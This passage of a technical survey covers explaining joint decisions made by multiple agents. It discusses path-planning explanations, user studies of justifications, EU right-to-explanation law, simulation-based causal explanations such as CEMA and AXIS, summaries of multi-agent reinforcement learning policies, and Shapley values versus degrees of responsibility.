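| Everyone's costs under every allocation | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| The replayed negotiation | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

In the larger problem, people found the replay the most convincing answer but the hardest to understand. Perhaps some were impressed by an argument they hadn't entirely followed. Only the people who objected gave ratings, so the groups were small. Another 40 students imagined dividing the work on a research paper and saw only the replay. Those who objected found it understandable but only moderately convincing.

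In simulations, explanations grew longer when people underestimated their colleagues' costs. People who overestimated those costs usually saw no better allocation that the others would accept, so they had no objections for an explanation to answer. The longest explanation had 8 steps out of a possible 31.

Other researchers have applied contrastive explanations to similar problems. Georgara and colleagues have a method for explaining how software forms teams, where forming a good team may require disregarding some members' wishes. Suryanarayana and colleagues list computational experiments on this method but no user study. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) combines language models with constraint solvers to provide contrastive explanations for real-world planning and scheduling problems.

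### Showing that robots won't collide

A supervisor who has to approve routes for a fleet of robots may first want to know whether the robots will collide. A map of the routes can't show this, because two routes can cross on the map even if the robots reach the crossing at different times.

In *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (2020), Almagor and Lahijanian divide a plan into time segments within which no two paths cross. Suppose Robot A drives east through a junction and reaches it after 2 minutes. Robot B drives north through the same junction and reaches it after 4 minutes. The supervisor sees two pictures:

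- **Minutes 0 to 3:** A's line goes through the junction, and B's line stops before it.
- **Minutes 3 to 6:** A's line starts beyond the junction, and B's line goes through it.

Neither picture contains a crossing, so the supervisor can see at a glance that the robots won't collide. A single picture would be enough if B drove around A's route, but B might then take 9 minutes instead of 6. A supervisor who wants fewer pictures may therefore have to accept slower deliveries.

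Software can easily divide a finished plan into as few segments as possible by extending each segment until two paths would cross, then starting the next. Finding a plan that needs few segments is much harder. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2022) recounts that Almagor and Lahijanian proved this problem NP-complete even for two robots, so no known method solves every case quickly. Planning routes for a fixed number of robots takes only polynomial time if the explanation doesn't have to be short.

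A planner that has to limit the number of segments must consider them while it is choosing the routes. *MAPS-X* (2020), which extends the approach to robots with realistic motion, explains that dividing up the routes after planning them finds the fewest segments for that plan, but a different plan might have needed fewer.

### What practitioners want to know

The pictures show that a plan is safe, but they don't explain why B had to be the one to wait. For *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (2022), Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues interviewed four specialists and collected questionnaires from ten to find out what people might ask about such plans. Two of the interviewees worked on warehouses, one on mining, construction and transport, and one on computer games.

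They suggested more than twenty kinds of question, most of which earlier research had not addressed. Some were about particular robots, such as why one had waited so long or always got to go first. Others were about the system, such as why one area was always congested or why one algorithm did better than another. Warehouse engineers might need answers while fixing a robot, and layout designers might use them to decide where to move a packing station. Managers would mostly want to know why the plan didn't perform better overall.

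Brandao and colleagues also showed the questionnaire participants sample explanations. One method forced a robot to take the path the user had expected, replanned all the routes and reported whether the result was worse. Another searched for the priority that would have given the robot that path. Several participants objected that such an explanation focused on one robot and left out the effects on the others. They also pointed out that a single event, such as a robot blocking an aisle, can cause a chain of delays. A useful explanation would identify that first event instead of describing each delay.

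Practitioners often use fast planners that don't guarantee the best routes. When someone asks why a robot took a detour, the answer may be that the planner never checked the shorter route. That explains the detour but doesn't justify it. The principle-based methods for elections have no equivalent to this kind of answer.

One interviewee doubted that explanations were the priority for people who work alongside robots, and thought it more urgent to make robots move as people expect. Brandao and colleagues reply that people may need a long time to learn to predict complex behaviour, and that explanations could speed this up. All the participants were experts, with no warehouse staff or other everyday users among them, so the study shows what experts think others would ask.

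### Do justifications make people more satisfied?

The largest of these experiments with people concerned voting. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, recruited 465 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person played one of 29 voters choosing the best of three cereal brands. They received a ranking of the brands and earned a larger bonus the higher the winner stood in it, but their first choice never won.

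A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw reasons that other people had written and rated as convincing. The rest saw up to three reasons generated by software, which compared the brands on six measures, including first places, last places and head-to-head results. The software kept only the measures on which the winner came first and ranked them by the size of the winner's lead. For example, if the winner had 12 first places and the others had 9 and 8, the differences would be 3 and 4, and the score for that measure would be (3 + 4)/29, or about 0.24.

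Both kinds of explanation raised average satisfaction with the result and acceptance of it, closing 13% to 22% of the gap between the scores without an explanation and the maximum of 5. The effect was larger for people whose last choice had won than for those whose second choice had. The software's explanations also reduced the share of people who thought another brand should have won, but the human-written ones had no statistically significant effect on this.

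Explanations made little difference when the winner's only advantage was having the most first places, perhaps because people already understood that reason. They helped most when the winner had fewer first places than another brand but led on the other five measures.

However, the study used each of two sets of votes twice, with a different winner each time, and the software found reasons for both winners. The results therefore show that reasons can make people happier with an outcome, but not that they help people recognise the right one. Some of the human-written reasons cited measures on which the winner wasn't the best.

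The comparison group saw no text, so some of the effect might have come simply from receiving an answer. In a 2023 experiment by Zehtabi and colleagues, a real comparison raised students' satisfaction much more than an empty apology, which barely raised it, so receiving an answer is less likely to explain the whole effect.

Such tests were rare when Suryanarayana and colleagues wrote their survey. Seven of the 19 works it lists included a user study, but of the nine about voting, only the cereal experiment did. Two years later, in the lecture slides *Explainability in Social Choice*, Endriss (2024) still answered "We don't really know (yet)" to the question of what makes an explanation good or convincing.

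### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. That person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. When the decision is necessary for a contract or based on consent, they can also give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

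In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what this information must include. The case concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither would a plausible justification unrelated to how the system reached its decision.

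The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data about them would have changed the result. This works better for a credit score than for a joint decision, where the result also depends on other people's data. If an explanation would reveal such data, like Alice's 8 o'clock class in the taxi example, a regulator or court may have to weigh one person's right to an explanation against another's privacy.

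Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include allocating work according to people's behaviour or personal characteristics, so a program that assigns tasks by employees' performance could qualify, while one that only checks when teachers are free might not.

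Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," National Law Review, July 2026). The 2027 date applies to the uses that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is separate from those duties, but it depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. The rights under the GDPR already apply.

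Both laws are easiest to apply when one organisation uses one system. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent negotiates with a staffing agency's agent, and a nurse ends up with fewer shifts. Each organisation can explain its own agent's offers and replies, but neither may be able to explain why the negotiation ended as it did. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, but does not specify how several organisations should share it.

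In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the organisation that produced the score as well as the one that made the final choice. It is less clear who has this duty when several agents adjust to one another and no single output is decisive.

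### Being able to change the decision

Reasons are of limited use to people who can't act on them. Woodgate and colleagues proposed in 2026 that people be able to contest decisions. This requires someone with the authority to reconsider a decision and a way for people to reach that person. The GDPR provides for this in some cases. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but doesn't itself give them a right to a new decision.

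The program by Zahedi and colleagues shows how an explanation can fall short of this. People can object to its allocation, but it refutes every objection because it treats its estimates of their costs as correct. If a task takes someone twice as long as the program estimates, a replay based on the wrong figure will only show them why their objection fails, when they need a way to correct the figure. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that an objection could start a conversation that gives the program the missing information, but they left this for later work.

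Sometimes a person other than the one affected must be able to override a decision. Suryanarayana and colleagues give the example of staff at a refugee resettlement agency, who need this power over the software's proposals. They also mention auditors, who need explanations to check that an organisation applied the same rules in every case.

Contesting a joint decision is also complicated because changing it for one person usually changes it for others. If a team member objects to doing task 2 and succeeds, a colleague has to do it. That colleague would then need the new reasons and the same chance to object. Otherwise, people who complained would gain at the expense of those who had accepted the first result.

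## Explaining an agent's action by what the others did

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what caused it, and in a group, an agent's own goals are often only part of the cause. A driverless car may change lanes to save time, but it has that goal on every trip. It changes lanes at this particular moment because another driver has cut in front of it and slowed down.

A car changed lanes because of another vehicle if it would have stayed in its lane had that vehicle driven differently. A record of what the car saw can't show this, because it saw many vehicles. Researchers therefore recreate the scene in a simulator, change what the other vehicles do and check whether the car still changes lanes.

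Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, found that one agent's behaviour can depend on another's. They trained pairs of agents to play Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen to make soup. They then described each moment of play with ten simple facts and built a substitute cook that chose its actions from those facts alone. To make the substitute behave like the original, they had to include what the partner was holding and where it stood. In an earlier test, a single agent balanced a pole on a cart with no partner. The agent succeeded in 78.7% of attempts, and a similar substitute succeeded in 78.2%.

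### Replaying a lane change

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that explains one agent's action by simulating how events could have gone differently. In one scenario, a driverless car is heading straight on towards a junction. A faster car, Vehicle 1, moves into the lane just ahead of it and then slows down. The driverless car plans to move to the left lane, and a passenger who sees this on a display asks why.

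CEMA adds the planned lane change to its record of the scene, then rewinds the record. It goes back to just before the lane change to find the car's own purpose. To find what the other vehicles contributed, it goes back further, to the start of the car's previous manoeuvre, so that the possible futures can include ones in which vehicle 1 never cuts in.

From there it simulates 100 futures. In each one, it draws a destination and a route for every other vehicle from a set of predicted probabilities, and the car's planning software chooses the car's own course. Some routes are so improbable that they might never come up, so CEMA evens out the probabilities. If a vehicle has *d* possible routes and route *i* has probability *θ*<sub>i</sub>, CEMA replaces that probability with

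(*θ*<sub>i</sub> + *α*) / (1 + *dα*).

In the main tests, *α* was 0.1. Two routes with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 would become 0.90 and 0.10.

CEMA then sorts the futures by whether the car changes lanes. Suppose the car changes lanes in 60 of them and reaches its destination in 20 seconds on average, compared with 26 seconds in the other 40. The lane change then saves an average of six seconds. CEMA makes the same comparison for collisions, harsh acceleration and the other factors in the car's decision, and reports the largest difference, which in this scene was the time saved.

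For the other vehicles, CEMA reduces each future to yes-or-no facts, such as whether vehicle 1 slows down, stops or turns right. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method, to weight each fact by how well it predicts the lane change, then ranks the facts by weight. It does this separately for the time before the lane change and the time from then on, because vehicle 1's early speed and later slowness could otherwise cancel out in the average.

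Finally, a text generator puts the top-ranked facts into sentences. CEMA's first answer to the passenger is that changing lanes will shorten the trip. If the passenger keeps asking why, the next answers are that vehicle 1 will be slower than the car, and that vehicle 1 will brake and turn right. Another explanation CEMA can generate is that the car would have gone straight if vehicle 1 hadn't cut in.

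The ranking follows a psychological model by Quillien and Lucas, in which people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick the cause most reliably associated with the outcome. The model can be used to choose between the two causes of the late linen in the hospital corridor, Robot A's stop and the dispatcher's timing. If robots usually leave together without delay, and delays mostly occur when one stops, A's stop ranks higher.

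A strong association can still mislead. Vehicle 1 brakes because it is about to turn, so braking and turning nearly always occur together, and the weights can't reliably show which one affects the car's decision. Vehicle 1 being "slower than us" is also partly a result of the lane change, because a car that stays behind a slow vehicle soon drives at the same speed.

The causes CEMA found nevertheless matched expert explanations of the same four scenes. Gyevnar and colleagues also enlarged the lane-change scene to 20 vehicles, which gave CEMA 180 facts to choose from, most of them irrelevant, and it still identified the same main causes. The ranking of causes changed little when they used fewer simulated futures or less accurate predictions of other vehicles' routes.

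### Did people like CEMA's explanations?

Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to watch animations of the four scenes and explain the car's behaviour in their own words. They collected 408 explanations and discarded 26 as empty. For each scene, they mixed the 25 best-rated human explanations with five from CEMA. Another 200 people each rated ten explanations per scene, drawn at random from this pool, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold.

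CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as human-written ones. The human-written explanations averaged 0.16 points lower, a difference that Gyevnar and colleagues report as statistically insignificant. Their printed p-value of 0.21 looks too high, though, because a difference of that size with a standard error of 0.08 would normally give about 0.05. When CEMA's explanations weren't in bold, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

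Half of the raters answered questions about their trust in driverless cars before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered afterwards. Trust was low in both groups but 0.11 points higher in the second, a small but significant difference. Several participants said they would have preferred more cautious driving. Telling people that the car cut its travel time won't reassure them if they think it took a risk to do so.

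CEMA matched the explanations of people who were not experts. The ratings measured how good an explanation looked, and nobody tested whether readers could predict the car's next move.

### Letting a language model choose the experiments

CEMA samples possible futures at random, and its designers must choose in advance which facts it considers. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a program that instead lets a language model choose what to try. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle carry out a different manoeuvre from a given moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing.

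In the lane-change scene, the model can look up vehicle 2 and rule it out as the cause because it was giving way. If the model makes the car stay in its lane, the car drives less safely and less efficiently in the simulator. If the model removes vehicle 1, the car stays in its lane without being told to, which is good evidence that the car was reacting to vehicle 1.

After each simulation, AXIS converts the results into text, because language models handle long lists of positions and speeds badly. The model drafts an explanation, chooses another command and repeats this for up to ten rounds, though four of the five models tested usually stopped sooner. It then writes a final explanation based on all the rounds.

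Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenes with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations in place of human readers. It rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how satisfying it was and, separately, on how well it agreed with an expert's account. It also used the explanation to predict a vehicle's destination and next action. The table compares each model's explanations without the simulator to those with AXIS.

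| Model | Correctness | Destination predicted | Next action predicted | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 2.86 → 2.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 | 2.69 → 3.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 | 2.81 → 2.36 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 | 3.19 → 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 | 3.33 → 3.37 |
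| No explanation | – | 0.56 | 0.53 | – |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. Gyevnár and colleagues scored the draft from each model's best round, which they chose by its preference and correctness scores. A real passenger couldn't choose that way, because scoring correctness requires a reference answer from an expert.

The predictions are a fairer test because they played no part in the choice of round, and their results are mixed. The accuracies are consistent with 22 questions per model, in which case GPT-4.1's gain of 0.14 would be three more correct answers. With DeepSeek-R1's explanations, the judge predicted both destinations and actions slightly worse than with no explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues think the longer explanations from reasoning models confused it. The judge also marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, an omission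 people might not mind.

AXIS did worst when vehicles behaved irrationally or were out of sight. The models seemed to treat every driver as obeying the rules, so they never tested a case in which a driver broke them. In another scene, a vehicle with priority stops, and the driverless car infers that the stopped vehicle must be letting through another one hidden behind a building. The prompts stated that vehicles might be hidden, but the models either missed the hidden vehicles or treated all the other vehicles as hidden.

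All five models are from earlier generations, so these scores are a poor guide to what a model from late 2026 would do with the same four commands. Even with a newer model, the scoring method would need to change, and Gyevnár and colleagues say the next step is a study with human readers.

### Summarising what a trained team does

CEMA and AXIS explain one vehicle's action at a time. People who supervise a team of robots may want to know how the team divides its work, but robots trained by reinforcement learning have no plan that supervisors can read. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together, and each adapts to what the others are learning.

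Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recovered something like a plan by observing a trained team. Their software runs the team many times and reduces each moment to yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has found the victim. It then counts how often one situation leads to another and builds a map of situations with probabilities on the links. For a drone and two ground robots on a rescue mission, the map had 63 situations and 577 links, too many for a person to follow.

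The software therefore finds the most probable route through the map and keeps only the moments when a robot finishes a task, which fit in a small chart. In the example, the drone and one ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots clear an obstacle, and the drone puts out a fire.

In a study with 116 people, participants answered on average 1.8 out of 2 questions about the robots' behaviour correctly with those charts, and 0.9 with animations of the same route. However, even the most probable route may be improbable. If a route has eight steps and each has a probability of 0.8, the team follows the whole route only 17% of the time.

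The same software answers questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" by looking for the shortest description that separates the situations in which the drone does this from those in which it doesn't. An earlier method for single robots, when applied to the team, mentioned the fire and the obstacle but omitted the help the drone needs from a ground robot. Boggess and colleagues limited the software to the robots and facts relevant to the task. Someone has to specify these in advance. With this change, people answered 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 2.3 with the earlier method.

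### Why the robots can't do it in another order

A supervisor who dislikes the plan may propose another. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) deals with questions about the order of tasks. In its example, robots II and III fight a fire, robots I and II remove an obstacle, and robots I and III rescue a victim. The supervisor asks why the robots don't follow a different plan, in which robots I and II first remove the obstacle, robot I then rescues the victim alone, and the fire is left until last.

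The software writes the proposed tasks, *τ*<sub>1</sub>, *τ*<sub>2</sub> and so on, as a formula:

P<sub>>0</sub>[◊(*τ*<sub>1</sub> ∧ ◊(*τ*<sub>2</sub> ∧ ◊ …))]

Here ◊ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula is true if there is some chance, however small, that the team completes *τ*<sub>1</sub> and later *τ*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The software checks every route on its map. If no route fits the proposal, it runs the team again from the situations that came closest, in case the map is incomplete.

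If there is still no match, the method looks for the first task that fails and compares the situations in which the team completed that task with the rest. In the example, it reports that the robots must fight the fire before they can remove the obstacle. It makes the smallest correction it can find, checks the proposal again, and finds that robot I needs robot III to rescue the victim. With both corrections, the proposal works, so the supervisor has learned everything that was wrong with it.

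This is the method behind the 88-person test in Kraus's 2023 talk, where explanations from an older method seemed to mislead people. The published study suggests that many may have lacked the information they needed rather than been misled, because they could answer "not sure". The older method reported only the first problem with a plan, and some questions were impossible to answer without knowing the second.

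Only a yes from the software is conclusive, because it means the software has found a route that fits. A no means that it found none in the runs it tried, and the experiments used only ten extra runs of up to 50 steps each. The slowest test, with nine robots and a proposal that failed in three places, took only about two minutes.

### Teams without a common clock

Both methods assume that someone can observe the whole team at once. In many teams, each robot acts on what it can see nearby and records only its own tasks. If robot 1 finished task B and robot 2 finished task C, it may be unclear which task was finished first.

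In 2025, Boggess and colleagues tested team plans on 20 people. The software that produced the plans joins the robots' separate records wherever two robots shared a task and leaves the order of tasks open elsewhere. Its answers include this uncertainty. For example, an answer might be that agents 2 and 4 can complete task C only after task A, and that task B *may* also have to come before C.

In a second study, 21 people used these answers to predict what simulated robots would do. For all three types of question, their predictions were significantly better with these answers than with ones that merged each robot's separate explanation, and they took no longer. The answers become less useful when the robots rarely meet. In the largest warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, the software listed 153 conditions for "when" questions, all of them uncertain.

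As each agent learns, it changes the situation the others face, so an explanation of a team's behaviour can go out of date during training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) derives logical rules from the behaviour of single agents and groups, and uses measures based on those rules to track how the behaviour changes as training proceeds.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that agents' spoken explanations weakened their human teammates' bond with them. The researchers attribute this to the agents' coordination, which fell short of the partnership that speech implied. They conclude that an explanation should be only as rich as the agent's ability to commit to a plan and to model its partner.

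### Partners who are also rivals

The robots in these teams share a goal. In a mixed-motive setting, where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, an action also affects how others will treat the agent later. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) studies this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. In the version it uses, players cannot talk, so they can signal friendship or hostility only through their moves.

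Suppose Austria's move helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople and attacks Venice. Orner and colleagues explain it in three ways, all based on simulation:

- **Who gains from the move.** The software fixes Austria's move, lets the others play as they normally would and repeats the turn many times. It reports the average result for each player. Here, Turkey gains and Italy loses, so the move is friendly to one and hostile to the other.
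- **What the others will probably do.** It shows each player's most common response in those simulations.
- **Who is a friend.** It simulates the turn again without fixing Austria's move and calculates the correlation between each pair of players' results. If Italy tends to do badly whenever Austria does well, the correlation is negative, and the two are rivals.

A player's result in these simulations is *R* + *γV*, where *R* is the reward for the turn, *V* is an estimate of how well the player will do from the new position, and *γ* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts. Methods that divide a team's result among its members, such as Shapley values, don't fit this game because the players have no shared result.

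To check the third explanation, two human players marked the friendliest and most hostile powers in 30 positions. The software's rankings agreed with the players' choices about as well as the players agreed with each other.

Orner and colleagues then recruited 26 people who knew Diplomacy and kept the answers of 23. Each person saw three positions, with a stronger and a weaker plan for each, and answered the same questions before and after reading an explanation. The table gives the share of people whose answers moved in the expected direction.

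| Explanation | More willing to use the stronger plan | Less willing to use the weaker plan | Felt they better understood the effect on friends and enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' probable moves | 57% | 52% | 23% |
| Who gains, and who is a friend | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| All three | 65% | 57% | 41% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the 23%.

The second study used a game that Orner and colleagues based on the prisoner's dilemma. Three suspects in a robbery exchange private messages, and then each declares the other two innocent or guilty. Language models played the suspects as a con artist, an honest and trusting person, or a selfish but fairly honest politician. Computer science students read part of a conversation and judged which of two messages a suspect should send next. Of the 38 recruited, 33 said they understood the explanations and stayed in the study.

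After reading an explanation of who would gain and who was a friend, the students moved towards the stronger message in 73% of cases and away from it in 5%. In 59% of cases, they changed their view of which suspect was friendlier so that it matched the explanation. In just 30% of cases, they felt they better understood how the messages would affect the others.

Both studies show that people follow such explanations, but they are weaker evidence that the advice was good. They counted a plan or message as stronger if the software estimated that it had the higher expected value, and the explanations included those same estimates. If the software had misjudged a position, people would probably have followed its advice just as readily. Neither study compared the explanations with false or empty ones.

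### Too many futures to try

No method in this section can try everything the agents might do. If each of 10 agents can choose among 5 actions, the number of joint actions in a single step is

5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625.

With ten agents and five actions each, a simulator that checked a thousand joint actions a second would need almost three hours for one step and about 3,000 years for every combination of two steps. An eleventh agent would multiply the number of joint actions per step by five. The game Diplomacy has far more, an estimated 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>64</sup> per turn.

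Even after the agents' situations are simplified, there can be a very large number of them. In Overcooked, ten facts about only two cooks allow 37,324,800 combinations. When the substitute cook met a situation that was not close to any in its records, it chose an action at random. The question-answering software of Boggess and colleagues benefits from leaving out irrelevant agents and facts. It failed to answer some questions about four rescue robots within an hour without that filter, but handled 19 warehouse robots in under four seconds with it.

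CEMA samples 100 possible futures instead of going through every combination of the agents' actions, so it can miss rare causes. If a delay happens only when three robots do something unusual at once, and the chance of that is one in a thousand, 100 simulations have less than a 10% chance of including it. AXIS could find such a combination by searching for it deliberately, but its models didn't include irrational drivers in their searches.

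### Plausible accounts that are false

Simulated explanations also depend on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose the hospital's scheduler decides which robot goes first by serial number, but someone builds the simulator with the rule that robots carrying samples go first. When the simulator gives Robot A linen instead of samples, Robot B stops yielding. The software then wrongly attributes B's yielding to the samples, and running more simulations repeats the error.

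The methods for trained teams have a similar weakness because they learn only from what the team does. If the robots always fight the fire before they remove the obstacle, the software will report that this order is necessary. It can't distinguish a fire that blocks the way from a habit the team picked up in training. A supervisor who mistook the habit for a physical limit might reject a faster plan that retraining would make possible.

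A language model can make a wrong explanation sound more convincing. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 explained the driverless car's lane change by saying that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space" for the car to improve its position. Vehicle 1 had actually cut in and slowed down, but a passenger would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Orner and colleagues had a related problem when they predicted the messages of language-model players by always taking the most likely next word. This sometimes produced outcomes that were unlikely when the models played normally, so they left predicted moves out of the second study.

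Simulation can catch some of these errors. If GPT-4.1 were right that vehicle 1 caused the lane change by making space, the car should have at least as much reason to change lanes without vehicle 1 on the road. But when AXIS removes vehicle 1, the car stays in its lane. This rules out GPT-4.1's explanation, provided the simulated car behaves like the real one.

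## Dividing credit and blame for a joint result

Simulation often shows that one outcome had several causes. In the hospital corridor example, both Robot A's stop and the dispatcher's timing made the linen late. Anyone who has to fix the fault, share out a bonus or settle a claim also needs to know how much each cause contributed. Two well-known formulas measure this, and they give different answers even for a team of three.

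### One bed and three robots

Suppose a hospital has to move a bed through a heavy fire door. Only Robot A can hold the door open, and either Robot B or Robot C can push the bed. All three help, and the bed gets through.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a team's result among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be what a group *S* can achieve without the others. Here *v*(*S*) is 1 if the group includes A and at least one of B and C, and 0 otherwise. In a team of *n* agents, the share of agent *i* is

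*φ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that doesn't include *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds when it joins *S*. The first is the chance that exactly the members of *S* are there before *i* if the agents arrive in random order. Three robots can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Robot whose arrival makes success possible |
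|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The formula gives the same result. A adds 1 when it joins B, C or both, and these groups have weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. B adds 1 only when it joins A alone, which has a weight of 1/6.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in *Responsibility and Blame*, published in 2004. An agent's degree of responsibility is

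1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that agent. The bed could not have got through without A, so *k* is 0 and A's degree is 1. It could have got through without B, because C was pushing too. If C had stayed away, everything would have depended on B, so *k* is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. The same goes for C.

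These degrees add up to 2 because they aren't shares of a total. The Shapley value divides a fixed total according to what every possible smaller team could have done. The degree of responsibility starts from what actually happened and measures how close the outcome came to depending on one agent. The hospital needs the Shapley value to divide a reward, but the degree of responsibility is more useful for judging whether the job would still have been done without one of the robots. Adding a third pusher, Robot D, would reduce each pusher's Shapley share to 1/12 and its degree of responsibility to 1/3. A's share would rise to 3/4, while its degree would stay at 1.

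The measures also differ when the job fails. Suppose A holds the door, but B and C both stay away. Either could have prevented the failure by turning up, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 for it. A Shapley division of the same loss, based on whose change of behaviour would have prevented it, gives B and C half each. This division can make each robot's fault look smaller because the other was also at fault.

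Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what an agent believed when it acted. Suppose B stayed away because it was 90% sure that C would push. B's degree of responsibility would be 0 if C pushed, since there would be no failure, and 1 if C didn't. B's degree of blame is the average responsibility it should have expected, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, even if C didn't push and B was fully responsible for the failure.

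### Learning agents that share a reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team often receives a single reward, so it is unclear how much each agent contributed. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, published in 2022, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez used Shapley values to measure each agent's contribution. They ran trained teams in two families of simulated games with some agents disabled and compared the rewards. A team of 20 agents can form more than a million different groups, so they estimated the values from a random sample of groups.

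A simulated agent can't be absent, so the researchers also had to decide what a disabled agent does, such as stand still or act at random. An agent that stands still in a doorway does more harm than an absent one, and this changes every agent's share. Heuillet and colleagues concluded that Shapley values can estimate each agent's contribution to the team, but that they describe general behaviour and can't explain a single run or justify a particular action. The hospital could use them to identify which robots it can do without, but not to find out which one made the linen late on Tuesday.

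Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic studied single runs in the same year. They adapted degrees of responsibility to teams whose members act step by step, each with a partial view of the situation. They argued that an agent's score should reflect how many of the causes it contributed to, and that an agent shouldn't be able to manipulate its own score. The original formula can let an agent reduce its responsibility for one mistake by making another. Suppose a robot blocks the fire door and also lets its battery run flat, and either mistake alone would have stopped the bed. Correcting one mistake then helps only if the robot also avoids the other, so the second mistake lowers its degree of responsibility for the first from 1 to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed a family of methods that take both points into account.

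An agent can also affect the outcome through what others do in response. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou et al., 2024) measures this part separately. Suppose an AI recommends a drug, a doctor considers the recommendation in later treatment, and the patient has a 60% chance of recovery. If the AI had recommended another drug, the doctor would have acted differently, and the chance would have been 80%. To find how much of this 20-point difference is due to the doctor's response, the method keeps the original recommendation but makes the simulated doctor act as they would have after the other one. If the chance of recovery is then 75%, the effect through the doctor is 15 points.

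This matters for blame because the AI's mistake did most of its harm by misleading someone. The researchers tested the method on a simulation of sepsis treatment. In 2025, they extended it to divide the whole effect of an action. They first split the effect between agents' later actions and changes in the environment, then used Shapley values to divide the agents' share among individual agents, so the two approaches can be combined. These methods, like the simulation methods for explaining single actions, depend on an accurate model of how agents and their surroundings would have responded.

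### Contributions that only work together

One objection to any such division is that some contributions can't be separated. Suppose two robots earn 10 points by carrying a cabinet that neither can lift alone. Two other robots work independently, and each earns 5 points by delivering parcels. The Shapley value gives every robot 5 points, although without one of its members the first pair would earn nothing and the second would still earn 5 points. A manager who saw only the shares couldn't tell the two pairs apart.

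Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it was never meant to describe how a team works. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, agents that add nothing get nothing, and an agent's shares from two separate jobs add up to its share of both. It might therefore be a fair way to divide a reward even when the agents' contributions are inseparable. This is a good defence of using the rule to divide rewards, but those who make it concede that the shares are a poor explanation.

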